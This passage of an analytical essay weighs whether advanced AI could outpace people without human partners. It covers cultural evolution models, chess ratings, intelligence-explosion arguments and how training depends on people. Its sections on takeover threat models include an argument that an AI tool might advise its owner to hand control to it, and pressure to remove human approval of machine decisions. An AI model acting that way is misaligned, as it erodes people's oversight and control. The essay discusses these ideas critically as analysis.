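- $\beta$ measures how widely the copies vary.
- $\varepsilon$ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, which enters because Henrich assumed a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, known as a Gumbel distribution.
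- $N$ is the number of people who learn from one another, and $\ln N$ is its natural logarithm.

In a group of $N$ people whose skills follow this curve, the best person exceeds the average by $\beta \ln N$. The average learner who copies that person falls short of them by $\alpha - \beta\varepsilon$. The next generation improves if the first amount is larger than the second.

Take a difficult skill with $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, numbers chosen only for illustration. With 4,000 learners,

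$$\Delta \bar z = -8 + (0.577 + 8.294) \approx +0.87,$$

and with 800,

$$\Delta \bar z = -8 + (0.577 + 6.685) \approx -0.74.$$

The larger population gets better at the skill every generation and the smaller one gets worse, though the people in both are equally able. A population improves only if it has more than $N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - \varepsilon}$ learners, which is about 1,670 here. For an easier skill with $\alpha = 5$, the threshold is only 83, so both populations would improve.

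Variation in copying helps because it occasionally produces an improvement that everyone can then adopt. More learners also help, but each additional learner adds less. Going from a thousand learners to ten thousand adds as much to the rate as going from a million to ten million, because the number of learners, $N$, enters the formula only as a logarithm.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why the Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians made about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. The Tasmanians had apparently lost some of the tools they once made. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists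 found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, fifteen for every one in layers 3,000 years younger, and no bone tools at all soon after that. Fish bones disappear from the record at around the same time. The bone tools may have been used to sew warm clothes.

Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, left out children and the old, assumed that men and women learned different crafts, and put $N$ at about 800. The model explains why hard techniques should vanish while easier ones survive, and stone tools did survive and even improved a little. It also explains why a gifted individual who reinvented fishing gear might make no lasting difference, since later copies would get worse again.

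A cold climate cannot easily explain the Tasmanians' losses. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived further from the equator and hunted similar animals, yet they made bone-tipped arrows using seven tools in a 14-step process. They had kept in touch with larger populations to the north. Henrich also points to the Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. Their equipment for getting food was as simple as the Tasmanians'.

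Critics dispute both the facts and the model. One archaeologist suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that it would be just as puzzling if people on a cool coast had never taken up fishing. According to a review of the archaeological record cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, the Tasmanians lost only simple bone tools and went on to make more complex things, such as clothes and canoes. If that is right, the main example shows much less decline than the model was supposed to explain.

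The dispute over the model is mostly about whom people copy. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) changed several of the model's assumptions and found that it largely held up. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) was much more critical. It argued that people in small societies learn chiefly from their parents, and that population size has no effect on skill if everyone copies only their parents or only the majority. It also questioned whether a less skilled population must switch to simpler tools. Fishermen whose catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90 can practise more, trade, or accept fewer fish.

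Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original paper had already included learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction $p$ of the time, the rate of change is multiplied by $p$, but the dividing line stays where it was. They think people typically learn from parents first and then update if they meet someone clearly better. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, people say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men learn elephant hunting from great elephant hunters. Tools also don't always get worse gradually. A bow is useless if its owner can no longer make a bowstring, however good the arrows are.

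Henrich and colleagues are more convincing about copying, since their model needs only some learners to learn from people other than their parents some of the time. Evidence from real toolkits gives their theory weaker support. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. But most studies of hunter-gatherers, the kind of people the theory was meant for, have found no such link. Henrich and colleagues answer that census population is the wrong measure, because $N$ is the number of people who share information, and foragers also learn from neighbouring groups. This is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute in the field, since nobody has recorded who learned from whom.

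### Experiments on copying

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who sees whose work. Henrich and colleagues list experiments with knots, jigsaw puzzles and virtual totem poles in which larger groups developed better techniques. In one, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) used a computer game to show people how to make a simple tool and a complex, more rewarding one. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the simple tool and lose the complex one for good. This resembles the loss of technology in Tasmania, but it happened within an afternoon and can't be explained by climate or tradition.

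*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports a paper-plane experiment that had the opposite result. Participants who could study one earlier plane made planes that flew further over successive generations, while those who could study two or four did not improve. The extra examples may have overloaded their memory. But people who worked alone improved about as much as those with one example, which suggests that paper planes are easy enough to work out for oneself. Henrich's model is about skills that people can't easily work out, so the result mostly limits where the model applies. It also shows that people don't necessarily learn more when they have access to more good examples.

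Two experiments published in 2024 bear on whether only humans learn this way. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees in two groups a puzzle box that released food only after a sequence of actions. In three months, none solved it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to solve it. Alice Bridges and colleagues, in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, used a box with two steps, only the second of which brought a reward. Untrained bees failed to open it, and the researchers could teach the first step only by adding a temporary reward. Yet about a third of the bees that watched trained demonstrators learned both steps without that extra reward.

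Vinding's "zero" is slightly too low, since apes and even insects can pick up from others something they did not find for themselves. Henrich also cites evidence that apes with more chances to mix beyond their close relatives have larger sets of local customs. In both experiments, though, the human trainers supplied the clever part, and the animals passed it on without improving it. The results are therefore consistent with the claim that only people build on what they inherit, generation after generation. But people now seem to differ from other animals more in how much and how accurately they copy than in having an ability the others lack altogether.

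### The argument from chess

Vinding has a separate argument against the scale that puts the village idiot just below Einstein. He looks at chess, where the Elo system gives every player a rating. If one player's rating is $D$ points below another's, the system predicts that the weaker player will score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A beginner starts at around 300 and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882. Estimates that Vinding cites put perfect play at about 3600. The beginner is then 2,582 points below the best human, who is only 718 points below perfection. On the idiot-to-Einstein scale, almost all the room is above Einstein. In chess, most of it is between the beginner and Carlsen.

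Chess engines have already reached the supposed ceiling. On the Computer Chess Rating Lists, where volunteers play programs against one another, the strongest engine, Stockfish, has been rated above 3600 in recent years. Elo ratings are meaningful only as differences between players in the same pool, so this rating doesn't show that Stockfish plays perfectly, or that perfect play must be rated far higher. Adding 500 points to every engine on the list would not change any prediction about their games. Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish against programs, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough idea of the gap between them.

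Chess also limits how far one player can be ahead of another. A player can't do better than win, and most experts believe that even a perfect player could only draw against a careful enough opponent. As players approach perfection, they draw more often and their ratings get closer together. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on designing computers or running a company, so the small gap between the best players may be specific to chess.

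Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game. A less obvious problem is that ratings reflect training as well as talent. A beginner rated 300 differs from Carlsen in talent, many thousands of hours of practice, and knowledge of a few centuries of published theory. The same child might be rated 300 one year and 1500 a few years later with much the same brain. The rating range is therefore weak evidence of how far apart human brains are, though it illustrates how much culture and training can add.

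Even taken at face value, the gap above Carlsen is not reassuring. A player 718 points behind can expect to score about 1.6 per cent, roughly three draws and no wins in a hundred games. A machine with a similar lead in business or war would beat people almost every time, even if it were not "many hundreds of points" above Einstein in intelligence.

The history of chess programs is perhaps more useful than the ratings. Computers first beat novices in the 1950s and did not beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power. This is decent evidence that a machine could take decades to pass through the human range, although people made all the improvements in those decades. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero began with only the rules and played random moves, then surpassed every human within hours by playing itself on thousands of specialised chips.

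### Could a machine do it again?

Bostrom could accept nearly everything that Vinding says about culture. In his own account, each generation builds on the achievements of the one before, and a better brain started this process. Henrich's formula shows how a better brain could do so. If 150 apes learn from one another and, for some useful skill, $\alpha$ is 8 and $\beta$ is 1, average skill falls by about 2.4 each generation, so the technique never catches on. If a change in the brain makes them better copiers, so that $\alpha$ is 5, skill rises by about 0.6 each generation and keeps rising. A moderate change in individual minds can therefore produce what looks from outside like an all-or-nothing change.

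Brains and culture may also have driven each other's growth. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* gives two leading explanations for the threefold growth of the human brain over the last few million years. One is an arms race of social scheming, and the other is a loop in which a growing stock of things worth learning favoured brains that could learn more of it. If the second is right, it makes little sense to ask whether brains or culture was the cause.

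The precedent does not support a sudden transfer of power. *Homo sapiens* is around 200,000 years old and farming around 12,000, and for most of the time in between people had no control over the planet. A new kind of brain took a very long time to produce that control. This delay is the strongest part of Vinding's case against expecting one improved machine to quickly overtake everyone.

The delay may not apply to machines, however, because early humans had to build their culture from nearly nothing and a machine can start with ours. One participant in the LessWrong discussion remarked that a language model built in 1950, before there was an internet to learn from, might not have been able to do much. Starting with our culture helps explain how a machine could catch up with people quickly, but it doesn't yet explain how the machine would pull ahead, since people have the same culture to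 draw on.

Defenders of the analogy usually turn to speed and copying, which had no counterpart when humans overtook apes. To illustrate speed, another participant imagined waking up for one day a month while everyone else lived through the whole month, and expected to be overwhelmed within a few such days. In Henrich's model, however, perfect copying means that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, so average skill doesn't change. Software that copies itself exactly would never lose a technique, as the Tasmanians may have done, but it wouldn't gain one by copying either. A million identical copies would add little to $N$ unless they learned different things.

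## Why a machine might need no human partner

To surpass people, a machine has to discover things they don't know. The autonomous account holds that machines will be able to do this on their own, and that once they can, anyone who keeps people in the process will lose to someone who doesn't.

### The argument from Good to Chalmers

Good's loop contains a step that is easy to miss, and Chalmers spells it out. With that step included, the argument goes like this:

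1. People will design a machine that is more intelligent than they are.
2. The more intelligent a designer is, the more intelligent the best machine it can design.
3. So the new machine can design something more intelligent than anything people can design.
4. People designed the new machine, so it is one of the things they can design.
5. So the new machine can design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same.

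Anyone who grants the first two premises has to accept the rest. As in Good's own version, though, the improvements could shrink each time.

Chalmers tried to close this gap by separating three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. "Soon" means within decades, and each premise holds only "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, complained that Chalmers, in a talk, had refused to define any of the three terms. The published paper does define them, although the comparison with a mouse makes the definition of AI++ imprecise.

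For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do so faster. The second premise depends on how people create AI, because some methods of producing intelligence are hard to extend. For example, getting better at human reproduction does not make the children more intelligent, and even a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Chalmers thinks machine learning is different, since researchers could probably soon improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

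Walsh (2016) objects in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that this confuses being able to do a task with being able to improve at it. Networks that had learned to recognise speech had not improved the method that trained them; human researchers had done so, slowly and with difficulty. People, too, find it easier to improve at one task than at learning in general. The objection works well for a speech recogniser, which cannot edit its training program. It has less force against a system that writes software, because a learning algorithm is software. Such a system might still be poor at thinking of better algorithms, but it could at least write and edit them.

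The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers considers the thesis the most promising place to attack his argument. He defends it by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average human allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average human designed nothing of importance. The example is weak, because Turing also had a mathematical education and colleagues, and most people of his day were not trying to design computers.

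Defeaters are whatever stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have. A nuclear war or an energy shortage would be one kind, but Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is more likely. People might decide against building AI+, or an AI+ might work out that creating a more intelligent successor is not in its interest. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government would try to prevent such research, the consensus was that it wouldn't, since preventing it would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

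The argument is partly compatible with the people-plus-tools view. Chalmers counts brains with implants and "technologically extended minds" as artificial, so the first AI+ could be a technologically enhanced person. He excludes people from later stages only by adding a claim that the three premises don't imply. He claims that a biological core limits speed and probably design, so enhancement is at best a first stage. Hutter says much the same.

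### Bostrom's formula and the crossover

How fast the loop would run is a separate matter, for which Bostrom offered a formula. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter of his book, gives it as

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. At first people supply all the effort. As the system improves, it contributes more, until it reaches a crossover, after which most of the improvement comes from the system.

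Suppose that people supply 10 units of effort, that the system supplies as many units as its intelligence $I$, and that recalcitrance stays at 10. Then, with time in years,

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{10 + I}{10}.$$

If $I$ starts at 1, the system at first improves by 1.1 a year, nearly all of it through human effort. It reaches the crossover, $I = 10$, after about six years. Seventeen years later it reaches 100 and is improving by 11 a year. People contribute only 1 of that 11, so progress would slow by only 9 per cent without them.

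Nothing sudden happens at the crossover in this example, but if recalcitrance is 0.1 instead of 10, the system gets from 1 to 100 in twelve weeks. Bostrom calls a transition to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Changing only the recalcitrance therefore turns a slow transition into a roughly moderate one, and nobody knows how to measure recalcitrance.

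One problem is that the formula is closer to a definition than a law, because some value of recalcitrance will make the equation true for any observed rate of improvement. The interesting claims are about how recalcitrance behaves. It might be low, for instance, if a system could suddenly use existing computers and human writing. But these resources can provide such a boost only once, and language models have already absorbed much of the writing.

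The example also favours the autonomous account by adding human effort to machine effort, which assumes that enough machine effort can make up for the loss of human effort. If the work needs something that only people supply, they remain a bottleneck however much effort the machine puts in, and the crossover is little evidence of whether the work can be done without them.

### Copies, speed and sleepless nights

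Some of a machine's advantages don't depend on its being cleverer than a person. Take a laboratory with 1,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year. Now suppose that a program is exactly as good as one average researcher from this laboratory, and that its owner can afford to run 10,000 copies, each thinking ten times as fast as a person. The copies work all 8,760 hours in a year. Compared with the human staff, they put in

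$$\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}000} \times 10 \times \frac{8{,}760}{2{,}000} = 10 \times 10 \times 4.38 = 438$$

times as much work. The program has no idea that an average researcher couldn't have had, but the owner has gained the equivalent of 438,000 people, and the original thousand are now about 0.2 per cent of the workforce.

Copying and speed help with different kinds of work, although they count the same in the sum. Ten thousand copies can test ten thousand compounds at once on a simulator, but they don't help much with a proof in which each step depends on the one before. Speed does help there. If the proof would take one person ten years, a single copy that is ten times as fast and never stops will finish it in twelve weeks. Both take chips, so an owner with a fixed number has to choose between more copies and faster ones. The sum, like Hutter's series, includes only the time spent thinking.

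Hardware comparisons make a machine's speed of thought seem more certain than it is. Good expected computer circuits to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to do an enormous number of things at once. The brain's components are slow but work in parallel, so a machine with much faster components would not necessarily think faster.

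Copies of a program can also share what they learn. When one copy learns a skill, the new version can be copied as a file and run on other machines. A surgeon who has mastered an operation cannot transfer her skill this way, and her students take years to acquire some of it. People think much faster than they can talk or write, so most of what they work out stays in their own heads, whereas computers can pass on results at roughly the rate they produce them.

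This answers the difficulty that identical copies add little to the number of learners in Henrich's model. If 10,000 copies go off and try different things, their results vary, and if all of them can then adopt the best result without loss, the shortfall $\alpha$ is zero. With $\beta = 1$, average skill rises each round by

$$0.577 + \ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.8.$$

The 4,000 people in the earlier example gained 0.87 in one human generation, which lasts decades. The machines' figure is optimistic, because combining what two copies have learned may be much harder than copying one of them. Still, the model that explains why people need a large, well-connected society also explains why a society of machines could outpace them.

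Consulting people would also slow down a very fast machine. If it thinks a thousand times faster than a person, waiting a day for an answer would take nearly three years of its own time. Hutter imagines fast software minds giving slow humans information as quickly as the humans can absorb it, until useful exchange between the two becomes impossible.

The research organisation RAND built an economic model around a similar contrast. In its "Tool World", AI only assists people and makes them more productive. In its "Agent World", agents do tasks at least as well as people and can replicate themselves. Replication matters as much as skill. A tool that doubles each engineer's output is worth more in a country with more engineers, whereas running more copies of an agent that can do the engineer's job takes only more computers.

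### Machines can use the tools as well

The usual reply to the people-plus-tools view is that machines can have tools, language and institutions too. An AI system can search a library, run a simulation or order parts from a supplier. As developers build better tools for people, they will by default connect their best AI systems to the same tools. In Engelbart's terms, the AI system replaces only the human and keeps the language, artefacts, methodology and training.

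The phrase "by default" matters because a government could reserve certain tools for people, though it would have to enforce that rule against everyone who stood to gain by breaking it. The reply also doesn't show that a machine works better alone than with a person, since a person might still contribute something the machine lacks.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern discusses whether a machine needs a human partner in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The terms "tool" and "agent" come from Holden Karnofsky, who suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. In his sense, a tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and displays the answer, while an agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky thought tools could be extraordinarily useful and much safer than agents, because a person would decide whether to act on each answer.

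Gwern's first reason for doubting that people will stick with tools is that approval takes time. Suppose a machine needs an hour to prepare a decision and a person needs an hour to check it. Without the person, the process would run twice as fast. If the machine becomes ten times faster, it needs six minutes while the person still needs an hour, so removing the person would make the process eleven times as fast. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Licklider's 15 per cent has the same effect, but here the person's share of the time grows as the machine improves, and so does the gain from removing the person. In high-frequency trading, where firms compete over tiny fractions of a second, no firm can stay profitable with many people in the process.

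His second reason is that agents should be better at finding answers. A medical trial that can stop early when the results are clear may need only a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. Similarly, a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a question will often learn more from less data and computation. He adds a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool. An agent can always refrain from acting, which makes it a tool, so it does as well as the tool where actions are useless and better where they help. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when to refrain, which it might lack in a new and dangerous setting.

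People who favor tools over agents can accept most of this argument and still respond that the expensive part of a modern AI system's ability comes from training a large model to predict existing text, which doesn't require the model to act on anything. An agent may then be a small addition to a very large tool. This seems a reasonable description of how many agents came about, but it doesn't help the person whose approval slows things down, because that small addition may be enough to replace them.

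*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, argues that a tool might advise its owner to put it in charge. If someone asks for the best plan their resources allow, those resources include the AI system itself, which is unusually powerful, so the best plan may be to hand control to it. The owner can decline, but would then be knowingly choosing a worse plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, argues that owners are not declining, and that AI companies are trying to make their systems more like agents because it makes business sense and users want it.

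An organisation can also keep a human in the process, which may satisfy a regulator, even if that person contributes very little. Gwern cites drivers who follow their navigation device and lose the skill they would need to correct it, and signs that operational pressure is leading the people who oversee American drones to approve decisions without real scrutiny. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the spread of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

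Customers also want only limited autonomy from an agent. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, argues that a machine that isn't truly autonomous has only its programmers' priorities, while a truly autonomous one would have its own and be beyond their control. He doubts that there are many stable intermediate cases. Competition may well favour a trading program that acts without approval, but no trader wants one that stops pursuing the trader's profits. So the economic argument explains why people might stop approving each step, but not why they would stop choosing the goal. If they lose that role too, it will be through error or loss of control, not customer preference.

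The autonomous account therefore combines claims that need quite different kinds of support:

| Step | Kind of claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that designs better than its designers can design something better than itself. | Logical | Whether a more intelligent designer really has a higher ceiling |
| Each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in design ability. | Empirical | How much harder each further improvement is |
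| Copies can multiply a research workforce. | Empirical | Chips, energy and how well copies divide up the work |
| Machines can use the tools that people use. | Empirical | The tool, since software is easier for them than a laboratory bench |
| An agent does at least as well as a tool. | Logical, with a condition | Whether the agent has learned when not to act |
| A person who approves every step limits the speed of the whole. | Arithmetical | How long the approval takes |
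| Organisations that remove the person will displace those that don't. | Economic | Whether speed is worth more to them than the errors a person would catch, and what the law allows |

The steps of the argument follow logically, but someone could accept all of them and still expect people to be useful for a long time.

### Does intelligence depend on its situation?

Yudkowsky brought up chimpanzees in reply to Chollet, who had argued in 2017 against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a mind improves by itself. Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system. A brain develops in a particular body, environment and culture, and becomes good at the problems they present. He suggested that a new human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea probably wouldn't survive more than a few days. He thought that most of our intelligence is outside our brains,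 in our civilisation. So a machine that rewrote its own program would be improving only one of the things that make it capable.

Yudkowsky answered that people and chimpanzees live in the same world, but people do better across a huge range of tasks, including many their ancestors never faced, such as walking on the Moon. He thought this was possible because the world is orderly enough for one kind of mind to be good at learning about most of it.

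These positions are each partly right, and they are closer than they seem. Chollet's argument works well against an isolated machine, which would be much like a human brain in an octopus's body. But companies train AI systems on the products of human civilisation and then connect them to it, so such a machine would be in a rather favourable situation. The remaining objection is about how fast the machine could improve. If ability depends on many things besides the program, a machine that improves only its program will sooner or later be held back by the others.

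Chollet's later work leaves more room for a machine that surpasses people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that in 2019 he distinguished success at particular tasks from the flexibility to cope with new ones, two ideas of intelligence that AI researchers tend to confuse. A chess program may play very well and have almost no flexibility. But flexibility comes in degrees, and a machine could have more of it than we do. Such a machine would still depend on its situation, as everyone does, but it would adapt to a new one faster than a person would.

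### If intelligence is not one quantity

Another objection is that there may be no single scale on which intelligence could grow exponentially. *Against the singularity hypothesis* notes that any such hypothesis has to specify a quantity that grows, and that in the best-known version the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a quantity exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are very many possible goals and environments. To get a single score, someone would have to list the kinds of task and decide how much each counts. One scheme might give a system 3.56, and another equally sensible scheme might give it a very different score.

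Even those who accept a scale of intelligence have to choose it carefully. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Chalmers concedes that rescaling can make his own argument fail. He restricts the argument to measures that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that ordinary notion has no precise content.

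The objection also deprives sceptics of an argument. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention mistakes no person would make, such as an image classifier taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. Such a mistake would put the classifier far below us on a single scale of intelligence, but if intelligence has many dimensions, it shows only that the classifier has a blind spot, like those that optical illusions reveal in people.

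Chalmers had anticipated the objection in 2010, and his answer is probably the best part of his paper. He replaces intelligence with two specific capacities. The first, $G$, amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more again. His example is programming ability. The second, $H$, is something people care about, such as the ability to do science. It need not amplify itself, as long as a large enough increase in $G$ always brings some increase in $H$. Suppose it takes a thousandfold increase in programming ability to get a hundredfold increase in scientific ability. If programming ability grows by 10 per cent a generation, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 if scientific ability grew at that rate itself, so science still explodes, but later.

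This answers the objection as it applies to the loop, but it means the loop would improve only capacities that correlate with $G$. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness, and leaves the general question open. A machine could therefore become superhuman at programming and remain ordinary, or hopeless, at much else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two differ in basic design.

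A lasting human advantage would keep people in the process only if it were at something the process needs. Being better at appreciating poetry would not slow a machine that designs chips. An advantage at handling laboratory equipment might, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel count manual dexterity among the things that machines still struggle with. But Chalmers adds that $G$ doesn't have to bring $H$ directly, as long as it brings the ability to create other systems that have $H$. A clumsy machine that was good enough at design would need human hands only until it had designed a better robot and a person or another machine had built it.

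## How much of today's AI ability comes from people

Today's AI systems contain no living tissue, so their hardware is disjoint from biology, but their abilities originate at least partly with people. Developers train them on what people have written, pay people to correct them and set them problems that people chose. Supporters of the people-plus-tools view can say that the ability is still indirectly human. But a system can learn from people without continuing to need them, just as a surgeon can keep operating after all her teachers have died. So for each human contribution, it matters whether a machine could now do without it.

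### What people supply at each stage

A large language model begins as a network of random numbers. In pretraining, developers show it text and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need roughly 250,000 years to read them all. People wrote most of this text. Developers now also include text from other models, which learned to write from people.

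A model fresh from pretraining merely continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI described how it had turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked the system's own attempts. From the rankings, a second network learned to give every answer a score $r$, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

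$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

This formula is the one used for chess ratings, with different units. If A scores two points more than B, people should prefer it 88 per cent of the time. OpenAI then trained the model to produce high-scoring answers, without a person having to read them. Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 even when InstructGPT was a hundred times smaller. In the same year, the AI company Anthropic had a model judge which answers were less harmful, using a short written list of principles. The human share of that task shrank from thousands of judgments to one document. This is close to Ashby's design, in which people choose the criterion and a machine does the selecting.

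As models improved, ordinary contractors found it harder to tell good answers from bad ones, so developers turned to specialists to write difficult tasks and marking schemes. For example, 262 physicians produced 48,562 marking criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025. A model does the marking, using the physicians' decisions about what a good answer contains.

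In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers can use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a pretrained model that it trained this way without demonstrations. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students, the model's share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. People had supplied problems, final answers and a scoring rule, but no worked solutions for this stage.

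DeepSeek's method compares several attempts at the same problem. An attempt with reward $r_i$ counts for

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If four of 16 attempts succeed, each success counts for about +1.73 and each failure for −0.58. If all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that can already solve the problem occasionally, and pretraining on human writing is what gets it that far.

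Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning then adds. A group at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that pretrained models, given enough tries, could solve at least as many problems as versions further trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA answered that longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions that the original model never found. Both groups studied small models far behind today's best, so neither result settles how much the method adds to the best ones.

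### A cultural technology

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are less like intelligent agents than like a cultural and social technology. They grouped the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. A market price sums up the knowledge of many buyers and sellers, none of whom sees the whole market. A language model similarly combines what many people have written, so someone who asks it about a leaking tap is drawing on the knowledge of plumbers.

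Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call every parameter of a model "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". They point out that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce text in which several perspectives question and correct one another, and that this becomes more common when training rewards only correct answers. They conclude that the models are rediscovering the social nature of reasoning. It seems at least as likely that the models picked up this habit from the many human arguments in their pretraining data, and that reinforcement strengthened it because it happened to help. That explanation would fit the cultural view rather well.

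The cultural view of where AI's abilities come from is hard to dispute, but it is less useful for predicting their limits. A mathematician also learned her language, notation and methods from other people, and she can still prove something that none of them knew. A technology for passing on culture could also add to it, and comparing AI to a printing press is a poor way to predict whether AI will.

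### Learning without human examples

AlphaZero is the classic case of a machine that needed no human examples, but its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, allows a cleaner comparison because DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on games by strong human players. The network trained on human games predicted human moves better, but the one that learned only by playing itself was beating it within a day, so the human examples were evidently a handicap in the end. However, Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning, because it has exact rules and a definite winner, and AlphaGo Zero could play nearly five million games in three days without affecting anything outside the computer.

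In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton propose extending the approach to the world at large. They argue that developers have nearly used up the best human data, and that imitating people cannot take a system beyond what people know. They want agents to learn instead from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable results. A health agent's rewards might depend on a person's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, though somebody would still have to decide which measurements matter.

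The main example is AlphaProof, which DeepMind first trained on about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The human proofs made it possible to find the rest, so their 0.1 per cent share of the total understates what people contributed. AlphaProof helped DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal language.

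Another group at Tsinghua also removed the human-written problems. In its Absolute Zero system of 2025, one model invents small programming puzzles and solves them, and a computer checks its work by running the code. The model gets the highest reward for inventing puzzles that it can solve only occasionally. A version with seven billion parameters gained about ten percentage points on a set of mathematics and programming tests, and slightly outperformed similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-made examples. Unlike AlphaZero, which started from random numbers, this model had already been through ordinary pretraining, so the "zero" refers only to the last stage of its training.

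### Heylighen's closed machine

Learning from experience requires something to experience. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made this the basis of a reply to Chalmers, who had considered building AI inside a sealed simulation as a safety measure. The title of Heylighen's 2012 paper says that a brain in a vat cannot break out. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence grows out of a rich exchange between perception, action and the outside world.
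2. A closed machine has no such exchange, so it could not become superhumanly intelligent by redesigning itself.
3. People, computers and other technologies already form a network with an enormous amount of this exchange.
4. So superhuman intelligence can emerge only in that network, which Heylighen calls the Global Brain.

The last step is the weak one, and the answer to Chollet applies here too. A machine connected to the world isn't closed, whether or not people take part in what it does. Models now routinely act through software, running a program, reading the error message and trying again. Robots also get some feedback from the world. In late 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had more than doubled their output on some difficult tasks, such as making espresso, partly by practising. But people had first demonstrated the tasks by remote control and then corrected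 mistakes, so the robots still depended on people.

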